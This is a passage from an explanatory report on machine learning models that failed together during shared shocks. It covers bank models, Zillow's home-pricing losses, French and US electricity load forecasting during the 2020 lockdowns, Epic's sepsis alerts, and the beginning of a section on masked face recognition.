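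About 35% of the banks, or nine of the 26, reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The other 17 apparently saw no decline they thought worth reporting in the first five months.

Bholat and colleagues thought the likely reasons were large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance (arrangements like payment holidays), which forced banks to recalibrate both their machine learning models and their traditional ones. This suggests that a bank could not have avoided the problem simply by using older statistical methods trained on the same history. However, this is the researchers' explanation, and the banks did not measure it.

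The survey has several other limits:

- It gives no size of loss. Banks could report a small or a large effect, but the researchers could not connect either to money or to the number of wrong decisions.
- The question covered every use of machine learning in a bank, from answering customers to catching money launderers. Nobody can tell how many of the nine had trouble with credit models.
- The 88% describes the assets of all the banks that replied. The nine with worse models might have held most of those assets or very few.
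- The banks did not say when performance fell or recovered, so the nine need not have failed in the same week or even the same month.
- Supervisors delivered the questions. A bank may hesitate to tell its supervisor that its models have gone wrong.

Half of the banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important. About 35% had become more willing to take risks with it, and the same share reported worse model performance. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), a shorter version published that February, recommended more continuous monitoring of models instead of one-off tests.

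Bounce Back Loans in Britain hardly depended on credit models, because lenders did not have to assess whether the borrower was creditworthy. Businesses made more than 1.6 million applications for these loans between March and October 2020. The government guaranteed the loans in full, so a wrong credit score could do little damage.

Bholat and colleagues also noticed that smaller banks were buying more ready-made models from outside suppliers, and warned that several banks using one supplier's model could put the whole financial system at risk. Their survey did not ask which banks shared a supplier, so it offers no evidence that this happened in 2020.

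### Zillow and its rivals

The clearest financial loss from a pricing model came a year later, in the American housing market. Zillow, a property website, had been buying homes directly from owners since 2018. In this business, known as iBuying, a company uses a model to make a quick cash offer, does some repairs and resells the house within months. Zillow briefly stopped buying in early 2020, but prices then rose at a rate new to the company, and it began buying faster than ever.

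On 2 November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about 25% of its staff. In the third quarter it had reduced the book value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. The division lost $422 million before tax that quarter, and the company expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses on houses in the fourth quarter.

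On a call with investors the same day, chief executive Rich Barton blamed the forecasts (Zillow Group, 2021). He said the business needed to predict prices accurately three to six months ahead and had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. Instead, the return on each home went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. On a $400,000 house, that is a change from a profit of about $23,000 to a loss of $20,000 to $28,000, when the target was to stay within $8,000 of breaking even.

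Zillow was good at estimating a house's current value. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) compared Zillow's public estimates, called Zestimates, with actual sale prices around an update in June 2021. The average error fell from 4.36% in the three months before the update to 3.41% in the three months after, so the estimates were improving in the same quarter that the company's house-buying business collapsed. But a $400,000 house will be worth about $424,000 in three months if prices keep rising 2% a month, and still $400,000 if they stop. A company that counted on the rise loses the same $24,000 on every such house it owns.

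In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, the finance professor Amit Seru explains that iBuyers prefer standard houses because a pricing model will overvalue some and undervalue others, and the errors should cancel out across many similar homes. The errors cancel only if they are independent. When price growth slows across the market, that shared cause makes the model overvalue all the houses, and owning more of them makes the loss larger.

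A company can overpay for homes even if its pricing model is right on average. Suppose the model values 100 homes $10,000 too high and another 100 homes $10,000 too low. Owners accept generous offers more often, so perhaps 20 of the first group sell and only five of the second. The company has then overpaid by an average of $6,000 on the 25 homes it bought. Zillow told shareholders that more sellers than expected were accepting its offers, which would fit this explanation.

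But Zillow's rivals faced the same market that quarter. Opendoor (2021) bought 15,181 homes, more than one and a half times as many as Zillow, and made a gross profit of $202 million. Offerpad (2021) reported a record gross profit of $53.1 million. Both still made a net loss after other costs, though RealTrends (2021), a property news service, reported that most of Offerpad's loss came from the cost of a merger.

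| Company and quarter | Homes sold | Loss | Loss per home sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow's home-buying division, third quarter 2021 | 3,032 | $422 million | about $139,000 |
| Opendoor, third quarter 2021 | 5,988 | $57 million | about $9,500 |
| Offerpad, third quarter 2021 | 1,673 | $15 million | about $9,100 |
| Opendoor, third quarter 2022 | 8,520 | $928 million | about $109,000 |

(The last column is only a rough guide. Much of the loss at Zillow, and at Opendoor in 2022, was on houses that had not sold yet, and Zillow's figure is for one division before tax.)

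The property analyst Mike DelPrete concluded in *Zillow Exits iBuying* (2021) that "This Was A Zillow Problem". From July, as the market began to cool, Opendoor and Offerpad paid less for homes while Zillow kept paying top prices. DelPrete removed the scale from the vertical axis of his chart to draw attention to this trend, so readers cannot tell how large the gap was. Bank of America's researchers also thought Zillow had overpaid. They looked at more than 300 of its homes and found that its purchase prices in Austin implied a rise of 27% a year since the previous sale, against an average of 6% a year over five years (Fortune, 2021). That comparison exaggerates the mistake because the five-year average includes the quieter years before the boom.

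Managers also contributed to the loss. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case for business students, describes Project Ketchup, an internal drive in early 2021 to catch up with Opendoor. Zillow stopped its pricing experts from correcting the model's valuations and sometimes raised offers thousands of dollars above the model's price so that owners would accept. Purchases rose from 3,805 homes in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third, more than its renovation contractors could handle, and the delays left Zillow exposed to the market for longer. Part of the $304 million is therefore money that managers chose to add rather than model error, and nobody outside the company can say how much.

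Gudigantala and Mehrotra attribute the ability of Zillow's rivals to avoid similar losses to more experience and slower growth. That explanation fits 2021, but a year later Opendoor (2022) cut the value of its own houses by $573 million and lost $928 million in a single quarter. DelPrete calculated in *One Year Later* (2022) that the reduction for each house it still held was nearly identical to Zillow's. Opendoor had noticed the mild cooling of 2021 and lowered its offers in time, but it failed to do so when the market turned sharply in 2022. Its better results in 2021 may therefore have been partly due to the smaller shock, as well as to the quality of its model.

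## Electricity demand forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Electricity companies check their forecasts against metered demand every day, so the effect of the lockdowns on their models is much easier to measure than the effect on retail or banking models.

Power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using, because storage is small compared with consumption. Companies therefore forecast demand, called load, a day ahead to decide which stations to run. They have to find extra power at short notice if the forecast is too low, and have arranged for power that nobody needs if it is too high.

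The most complete measurements come from France. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) applies a dozen forecasting models to the country's half-hourly load up to 7 June 2020. All three authors worked at EDF, the main French electricity supplier.

### Why the French model forecast too much

The standard model in the study is a generalized additive model, which adds up several separate effects. EDF used this type of model as its main forecasting tool. Apart from a slow trend over the years, the inputs were:

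- the calendar, meaning the day of the week, the time of year and whether summer time applies
- the temperature, including averages that reach back over previous days
- the load at the same time one day earlier and one week earlier

Each of the 48 half-hours in the day had its own model, which the researchers trained on data from 2012 to August 2019.

The errors came from the way the model combined the day of the week with the previous day's load. Suppose that at 10 a.m. France normally uses 50 gigawatts (GW) on a Sunday and 60 GW on a Monday, so the model has learned to add 10 GW on Mondays. In a lockdown, offices and factories stay shut and Monday's load is only 52 GW, but the model still forecasts 60 GW, which is 8 GW too high. On Saturdays the model could forecast too little demand, because it subtracted the usual end-of-week fall from a Friday load that was already low.

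When Obst and colleagues let a forecasting model adjust to the first month of lockdown, the weight on the previous day's load dropped for working days, most of all for Mondays, and rose for weekends, most of all for Saturdays. Demand on every day had come to resemble demand on a Saturday. This is concept drift, since a cold Tuesday in March now had a much lower load than before.

Enedis, which runs most of France's local power lines, estimated that electricity consumption fell by about 10% during the lockdown. Small and medium-sized firms used 20% less, while homes and the smallest businesses together used about the same as before, because households used more and offset the drop from closed shops. The fall grew during the first week and then held steady. Enedis compared actual consumption with its forecast for normal times and used the forecast's error as an estimate of the lockdown's effect.

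Forecasters usually report the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). For each half-hour, they divide the size of the gap between the forecast and the actual load by the actual load, then average these percentages. If one forecast is 4% too high and the next is 2% too low, the MAPE is 3%.

They also use the root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large misses. It is the square root of the average squared error, measured in megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt). Errors of 1,000, 1,000 and 4,000 MW average 2,000 MW, but their RMSE is about 2,450 MW.

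Before the lockdown, the standard model for forecasting French electricity demand had a mean absolute percentage error of 1.39%. The error rose to 4.83% from 16 March to 15 April and was still 3.12% from 16 April to 7 June. In the first month, the root mean square error rose from 1,085 MW to 2,961 MW, which is roughly the output of three of France's smaller nuclear reactors. Experts had to correct the forecasts.

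The forecast error was only about half the size of the fall in demand, probably because two of the model's inputs were recent loads. Once those loads had dropped, the forecast dropped too, but by less.

| Model (MAPE) | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Self-updating, no break entered | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
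| Self-updating, break entered | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model with Italian adjustment | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| "Every day is Saturday" | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted mix with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

### How the model updates itself

The self-updating versions use a Kalman filter, a standard method from 1960 for tracking something that changes over time. Obst and colleagues kept the shape of each effect in the additive model and attached a multiplier to it. The filter adjusts these multipliers after every observation:

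1. It forecasts the load with the current multipliers.
2. When the actual load arrives, it calculates the error.
3. It corrects the multipliers to remove a share of that error. The share is large if the multipliers are uncertain and small if load is naturally noisy.
4. It reduces its uncertainty about the multipliers, since it now has one more observation, and then adds a small fixed amount back because conditions may have drifted since.

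Suppose the forecast is 60 GW and the actual load is 54 GW. If uncertainty about the multipliers contributes a variance of 0.25 to the forecast and random noise contributes 1, the filter corrects 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%, of the error. The next forecast under the same conditions is 58.8 GW, which is still 4.8 GW too high.

The filter's formula for its uncertainty does not include the size of the error, so its uncertainty is the same after a 6 GW miss as after a 0.1 GW miss. A person might take the larger miss as a sign that something had changed. The researchers had also set the fixed amount in step 4 using data from before the pandemic, so the filter kept correcting at a pace that suited ordinary years.

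This is why someone has to enter the date of the break into the model. On the first day of the lockdown, the researchers added a large amount to the filter's uncertainty, which returned it to roughly its level before any data. If the variance in the example jumps to 49, the filter corrects 49/50, or 98%, of the error, and the next forecast is 54.1 GW. The uncertainty then shrinks to about 1, so the filter corrects only about half of the following error and soon settles down.

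Entering the break cut the self-updating model's error in the first month from 3.66% to 2.73%. Another version of the filter assumed that the multipliers never drift. Without the break, it did no better than the standard model at first, with an error of 4.81%, because a few weeks of lockdown data had little weight against years of older data. With the break, its error fell to 2.79%.

### A week's warning from Italy

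Even a filter that corrects 98% of its error can do so only after a day of bad forecasts. Italy had locked down on 9 March, a week before French behaviour changed, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data to prepare the French model in advance.

They built a similar model for Italy, trained it on 2015 to 2019 and then adjusted it to Italian load from 28 February onwards. They took the change in each coefficient, scaled it by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added it to the matching French coefficient. (They left out the effect of the time of year, which differs between countries.)

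Over only two days, 16 and 17 March, the French model with the Italian adjustment had an RMSE of 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the standard model and 2,674 MW for the filter with the break. The adjustment could not learn from French data, and Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption in the second month. By then the adjustment made the forecasts worse, with an error of 6.09% against 3.12% for the unadjusted model. The data from Italy, which the same event hit earlier, was useful for a couple of weeks at most.

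### A bad model that improved the mix

The "every day is Saturday" model was the standard model with the day of the week permanently set to Saturday. On its own, it was less accurate than the standard model even during the lockdown, with an error of 6.09% in the first month. Its forecasts were too low, probably because it subtracted the usual Friday-to-Saturday drop from a load that had already fallen.

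The Saturday model was still valuable in a weighted average because the other models mostly forecast too much. For example, if they forecast 56 GW, the Saturday model forecasts 50 GW and the actual load is 54 GW, an average that gives the Saturday model one third of the weight is exactly right. An average of forecasts that are all too high will also be too high. In the first month, the average without the Saturday model had an error of 3.01%, worse than the best single model. Adding the Saturday model cut the error to 2.54%, the lowest of all.

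The weights depend on each model's past performance, but new models have no record to base a weight on. The researchers gave each new model one twelfth of the weight on the first day of lockdown and divided the rest among the existing models in proportion to their previous weights. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues, 2012) had already tested ways of mixing models that make forecasts only under certain conditions. On Slovakian and French data, mixing reduced the average error and made occasional large errors less harmful.

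The Saturday model's usefulness faded as France reopened. From 16 April, the mix was slightly better without it, at 1.44% against 1.49%.

These results probably overstate the methods' accuracy a little. The study used observed temperatures, whereas a real forecaster would have only a weather forecast, so every error in the table is somewhat too low. The comparison between models is still fair because they all used the same temperatures. Hindsight was a bigger advantage. The official lockdown began at midday on 17 March, but the researchers dated the break to 16 March because they could see afterwards that behaviour had already changed. They also added the Saturday model after seeing that lockdown days looked like Saturdays. A forecaster might have guessed this from the Italian data, but the researchers already knew it.

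### New York and California

*Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (Wang and Wang, 2021) tested three kinds of neural network on electricity load in New York State. The networks' errors were between 2.78% and 3.22% in normal conditions, and between 4.48% and 5.32% in the ten weeks after the stay-at-home order of 22 March 2020. The networks differed in design but had trained on the same history, and all three became less accurate.

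Wang and Wang then trained the networks only on weekends from before the order, similar to the French idea of treating every day as Saturday. That cut the errors to between 3.85% and 4.13%. One network improved a lot, and another improved modestly, from 4.48% to 4.04%.

Data about the pandemic helped less than weather data. When the researchers retrained the networks each week with the latest data, those that used weather had errors of 4.04% to 4.26%. Errors were 4.84% to 5.26% for networks that used Google's figures on how many people went to work, and up to 8.05% for those that used the number of COVID-19 cases and deaths, which is a poor guide to when people use electricity. The weekly retraining also caused a spike in errors in the seventh week, which the researchers could not explain.

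These academic models were not the ones used in New York's control room. *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (Alonge and Edelson, 2020), written by the grid operator's staff, described running a separate "COVID model" alongside the normal production model in June 2020 and doing extra rounds of training. The staff were also tracking each region separately because load fell much further in New York City than upstate.

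California's lockdown had a smaller effect. S&P Global (2020) reported on 1 April that weekday load there had fallen by 5% to 8% in the second half of March and that the forecast errors of the grid operator, CAISO, had increased. Like the French researchers, CAISO looked to places that had locked down earlier, and based on Italy and Spain it expected the fall to level off after about three weeks. In its own review, *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020), CAISO found an average weekday reduction of only 2.4% over the four months to late July. To isolate the effect, it reran its forecasts with the actual weather, which left the lockdown as the main remaining cause of unusual errors.

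CAISO also reported no effect on grid reliability. The direction of the errors helps explain why a failure on this scale did not cause blackouts. MAPE treats a forecast that is 3% too high and one that is 3% too low as equally bad, but as *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) explains, a forecast that is too low can leave a utility short of power. The lockdowns mostly made forecasts too high, which wastes money. A sudden 10% rise in demand would have been far more dangerous, even if it had produced the same MAPE.

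### Filters that work out the speed of change

Entering a break by hand works for a lockdown because its date is known. It is less suitable for unannounced changes, and it can make later forecasts worse. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) tested filters with a break entered at 1 March 2020. The competition was to forecast load in January and February 2021 at an undisclosed location that used about 1,100 MW. The break raised the average error from 17.0 to 28.4 MW for an additive model whose filter assumed no other drift, but slightly lowered the error for a simple linear model. The break might have increased the error because it made the filter rely mostly on data since March 2020, which did not yet include a full winter.

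Their alternative, VIKING, treats the speed of change as another unknown quantity and re-estimates it after each observation. If forecasts keep missing by more than the usual noise would explain, the estimated speed rises and the filter corrects more of each error. This removes the weakness of the ordinary filter, whose confidence does not depend on its errors. With the additive model, VIKING had an average error of 12.7 MW, against 15.3 for the ordinary self-updating version and 14.3 for the version with the break. (The researchers improved VIKING after the competition ended, so they did not achieve the 12.7 MW live.)

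The competition also showed that human intervention can make forecasts worse. De Vilmarest and Goude, who won, changed their mix of models repeatedly during the month. For one day they relied on a single model because it had done well the previous week and seemed good on Mondays. Their final error was 10.84 MW, and they calculated that it would have been 10.51 MW if they had left the original mix alone.

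The winter of 2022–23 tested forecasting models, as high energy prices and a government campaign led French people to save electricity. Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues (2023) found in *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* that demand from 10 October to 1 March was 10.6% below what the season and temperature would normally produce. The drop was close to that of the first lockdown and lasted much longer.

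During the energy-saving period, a fixed additive model had an error of 3.5%. A Kalman filter reduced the error to 1.9%, and VIKING and a mix of models each reduced it to 1.8%. Adding data from the mobile phone operator Orange on how many people were at work reduced the mix's error to 1.6%. The phone data helped more than the Google data did in New York, though the two cover different shocks. It helped partly because it also captured holidays.

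Demand also changed more slowly than in March 2020, taking about five weeks to reach its new level instead of about one, so a self-updating model had more time to adapt.

A grid company needs forecasts for individual substations as well as for the whole country, so the same methods had to work in many places at once. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) estimated additive models and filters on some local demand series and reused them for the others. Combinations of these models beat ordinary individual models, especially in the first lockdown, and did not need an expert to adjust each one. That matters in a common-mode failure, when every substation's forecast needs correcting in the same week.

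Self-updating is harder for forecasts made months ahead, because the actual load arrives too late to correct them. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) tested such forecasts on 24 European countries from 2015 to 2024. One part of the model assumes that recent changes in the level of demand will last. In many countries, this assumption helped less during the first lockdowns, when demand fell sharply and then recovered. Adding information about the lockdowns improved the forecasts, but that information would not have been available months in advance.

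### Forecasts in 2026

French research on load forecasting still relied on self-updating models in 2026. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) combined an additive model with VIKING, a self-updating state-space method. They tested the combination on load data from 2023 and 2024, using real weather forecasts instead of observed temperatures. Dumas works for RTE, which runs the national transmission grid, and Thorey works for Enedis.

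Researchers ran the model on three weather forecasts and averaged the resulting demand forecasts. In 2023, the day-ahead RMSE was 1,112 MW with the best single weather forecast and 1,085 MW with a weighted average. In 2024, it was 1,000 MW and 961 MW. A plain average did almost as well. Averaging reduces the risk that many models will fail together because they rely on the same weather forecast, though two of the three forecasts come from the same European centre.

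The standard French model also happened to have an error of 1,085 MW before the lockdown, when it had the advantage of observed temperatures, but the comparison is rough because the years differ. De Vilmarest and colleagues also estimate a margin of error around each forecast, using fixed settings. After a sudden shock, the forecast might adapt within days while the margin was still too narrow.

Some newer changes in demand do not resemble those during the lockdowns. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* reports that data centres now account for about 5 GW, or 15% to 20%, of demand at the American utility Dominion Energy.

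According to the same 2026 paper, these centres respond little to temperature outside the summer, although temperature is one of the main inputs of an ordinary load model. The change is gradual and concentrated in certain regions, so forecasters have time to adapt.

Researchers are also testing foundation models for load forecasting. These large models are trained on many kinds of time series and can forecast a new one with little or no extra training. They forecast well in general, but their behaviour during the hours of highest demand was still poorly understood. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) compares them with older methods during those hours, when a forecast that is too low can overload local lines.

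## One sepsis model in 24 hospitals

The forecasting programs in France, New York and California were different models that made similar mistakes. In American hospitals, the pandemic affected many copies of one company's sepsis model, which makes this the closest case so far to a foundation model with many users. This case is harder to judge, because researchers still disagree about how to define sepsis, while a grid operator learns within a day how wrong its forecast was.

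Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise early because a fever or a racing pulse can have many other causes.

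### How the model raises an alert

More than half of American hospitals and health systems use medical records software from Epic Systems, which released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a logistic regression. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The measurements include the patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs such as temperature, laboratory results and medicines. Epic set the weights using records from three health care organisations, and every hospital that installed the model used the same weights.

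The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alert when it reaches a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan chose 6. Karandeep Singh, who heads the university hospital's committee on clinical AI, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score represents the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. A hospital that chooses 6 therefore accepts many false alarms, because even if the scores were perfectly accurate, 94 of every 100 patients who scored exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in that time.

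Each alert makes work for someone. Epic's *Diagnosing Pediatric Sepsis Within Two Minutes* (2020) describes the routine for children at Michigan: a notification appears on the nurse's phone, the nurse screens the child immediately and, if necessary, calls in colleagues to discuss treatment. (That account covers the children's service, not the adult model.)

### Fewer patients, more alerts

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses said there were far too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether alerts had increased there and at other hospitals. They collected the model's scores from 24 hospitals in four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between 3 November 2019 and 25 April 2020.

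The researchers applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. This makes the hospitals comparable, but the alert counts differ from the number of notifications nurses received. Some hospitals use a threshold of 5, and Michigan had switched its alerts off for part of the period.

They then lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 patient:

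| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

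Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, mainly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery. But daily alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. The increase happened gradually over about three weeks. Alerts had levelled off by the end of the data, so the study cannot show how long the increase lasted.

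The rise also did not happen at every hospital. The share generally went up in the larger hospitals, but the smaller ones varied more. Large hospitals have most of the patients, so the totals in the table mostly reflect them. The hospitals are also lined up by first case, so two that seem to change at the same time may have admitted their first patients weeks apart. Singh believed many other hospitals around the country saw the same rise, but the study measured only these 24.

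### Sicker patients or a different disease

Part of the increase came from a drop in the number of patients. When a hospital postpones knee operations, it loses many of the patients least likely to trigger an alert. In the first week after the first case, the number of alerts hardly changed, but the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 11%.

Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 953 out of 6,634, or 14%. Their absence also could not have added any alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from patients who were sicker than the earlier ones, ill in a different way, or treated differently by their doctors.

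COVID-19 brought sicker patients. More than a quarter of those admitted with it in the first wave went to intensive care or died. An alert for such a patient could well be correct, in which case the model was working and the hospital had more emergencies than its nurses could handle.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) gave a different explanation in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that Michigan had to deactivate the model because of "spurious alerting", and that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In other words, they blamed concept drift, with the same symptoms now pointing to a different illness.

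Suppose that in 2019, 20 of every 100 patients with fever and breathlessness had bacterial sepsis. In April 2020, the usual 100 arrive along with 100 COVID-19 patients who have the same symptoms, and only five of the COVID-19 patients also have bacterial sepsis. The true share is now 25 in 200, or 12.5%, but the model still scores every patient as if it were 20%. If the new patients had the same illnesses as the old ones in more severe form, their high scores would be right.

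The letter presents the Michigan case as an example and gives no figures for it. Singh, an author of both papers, chaired the committee that made the decision, so the letter is good evidence of why Michigan acted but weaker evidence that the extra alerts were false. The alert study, published four months later, is more cautious. It mentions dataset shift as a possible cause, says that sicker patients and cancelled operations could explain the higher share, and acknowledges that it did not measure accuracy.

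Deciding which alerts were false is also difficult in principle, because severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, which is usually defined without regard to the type of germ. Many hospitals had built their response around bacterial infections, so a correct alert could still lead to treatment with antibiotics, which do nothing against a virus.

The two papers describe Michigan's action differently. The letter refers to the committee's decision to "decommission" the model, while the alert study refers to a pause. "Pause" fits better, because the hospital was using the original model for alerts again by the time it installed a new version in November 2024.

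### Already weak in 2019

The best evidence on accuracy comes from before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, examined 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. So only 843 of the 6,971 alerts, about 12%, were for patients who had or would develop sepsis, and staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case. (The 18% covers a patient's whole stay, so it is not comparable with the 9% on an average day in the table.)

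The researchers also calculated the area under the curve, or AUROC. If you pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the AUROC is the chance that the model gives the first a higher score. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Epic model got 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Its developers identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh complained that the model learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when they would recognise them.

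Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020. Its AUROC was 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when they also excluded scores from after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. The model seems to have relied largely on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

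Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the 2021 validation, objecting that the threshold was too low and that a higher one would suit nurses and physicians. But Michigan used a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of cases missed at 6.

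The pandemic may not have made the model much worse. The Michigan figure was 0.63 before the pandemic and 0.62 for a period that includes nine months of it, although the earlier months in that period would dilute any drop. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study by Lyons and colleagues, which found that the model separated sepsis patients from others about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts.

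This isn't conclusive, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a patient with sepsis scores 7 and one without it scores 4. If the pandemic adds three points to both, they score 10 and 7. The AUROC doesn't change, but the second patient's score is now high enough to trigger a false alarm. A model can therefore rank patients as well as before and still produce far too many alerts.

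Some evidence also suggests that the model ranks patients less accurately when they are sicker. The study by Lyons and colleagues covered more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. This compares different hospitals, not the same hospital before and after March 2020. Still, showing that patients were sicker would not show that the model was working well, since it may perform worst on sicker patients.

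The fixed threshold was therefore a latent flaw in the strict sense, because it kept the number of alerts bearable only while the mix of patients stayed roughly the same. Any hospital that had set its threshold in normal times was exposed to the same problem. The model's weak accuracy was not latent, since it caused missed cases and false alarms throughout 2019.

Because the model's accuracy was weak, hospitals lost little by pausing it. In the 2019 data, it caught 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about four a week. An alert might have made a difference for these patients, and a hospital that switched the model off had to find them in some other way.

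### Epic's second version

Epic did not comment on the 24-hospital study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. In November 2022 the company released a second version of its sepsis model. The new version replaced the single weighted sum with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. It was also trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals could retrain it on their own patients.

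The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had tuned the new model to its own data. The new model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. It did almost as well at spotting sepsis before doctors did, a task the original had failed at Michigan.

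False alarms remained common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. Staff would need to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. The model needs a blood count to give reliable scores in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out.

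The model's measured performance depends heavily on whether researchers evaluate it per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston. When they used only each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they used every hourly prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

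Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced the later, correct one. A hospital that muted alerts to cope with a surge might therefore lose much of the model's benefit.

Local training also affects how similar the copies are. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so the same score meant different things in the two places. The copies still share a design, a list of inputs and a definition of sepsis, and because each was trained only on its own hospital's past data, none would have seen a new disease before.

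None of the three 2026 studies tested the model in such conditions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested for drift at Mass General Brigham, one of the four health systems in the 2020 study, and found none, but its data ran from March to August 2024, when nothing comparable to the first wave happened.

Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used the original.

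## Face recognition after people began wearing masks

The 24 hospitals all used one company's sepsis model, so it is not surprising that many had trouble in the same weeks. Face recognition programs come from dozens of competing developers, yet they also got worse together when people began wearing masks in spring 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 89 of these programs on the same photos, so their failures are easy to compare.

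### How a program compares two faces

Phones and passport gates use one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photos show the same person. The program finds the face in each photo and turns it into a list of numbers, called a template. Training adjusts this step so that photos of the same person give similar templates and photos of different people do not. The program scores how similar the two templates are and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold.

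Suppose a passport gate opens only if a traveller's new photo scores at least 80 when compared with the passport photo. The passport's owner might score 92 without a mask, while a stranger using the same passport might score 30. If a mask lowers the owner's score to 74, the gate stays shut.

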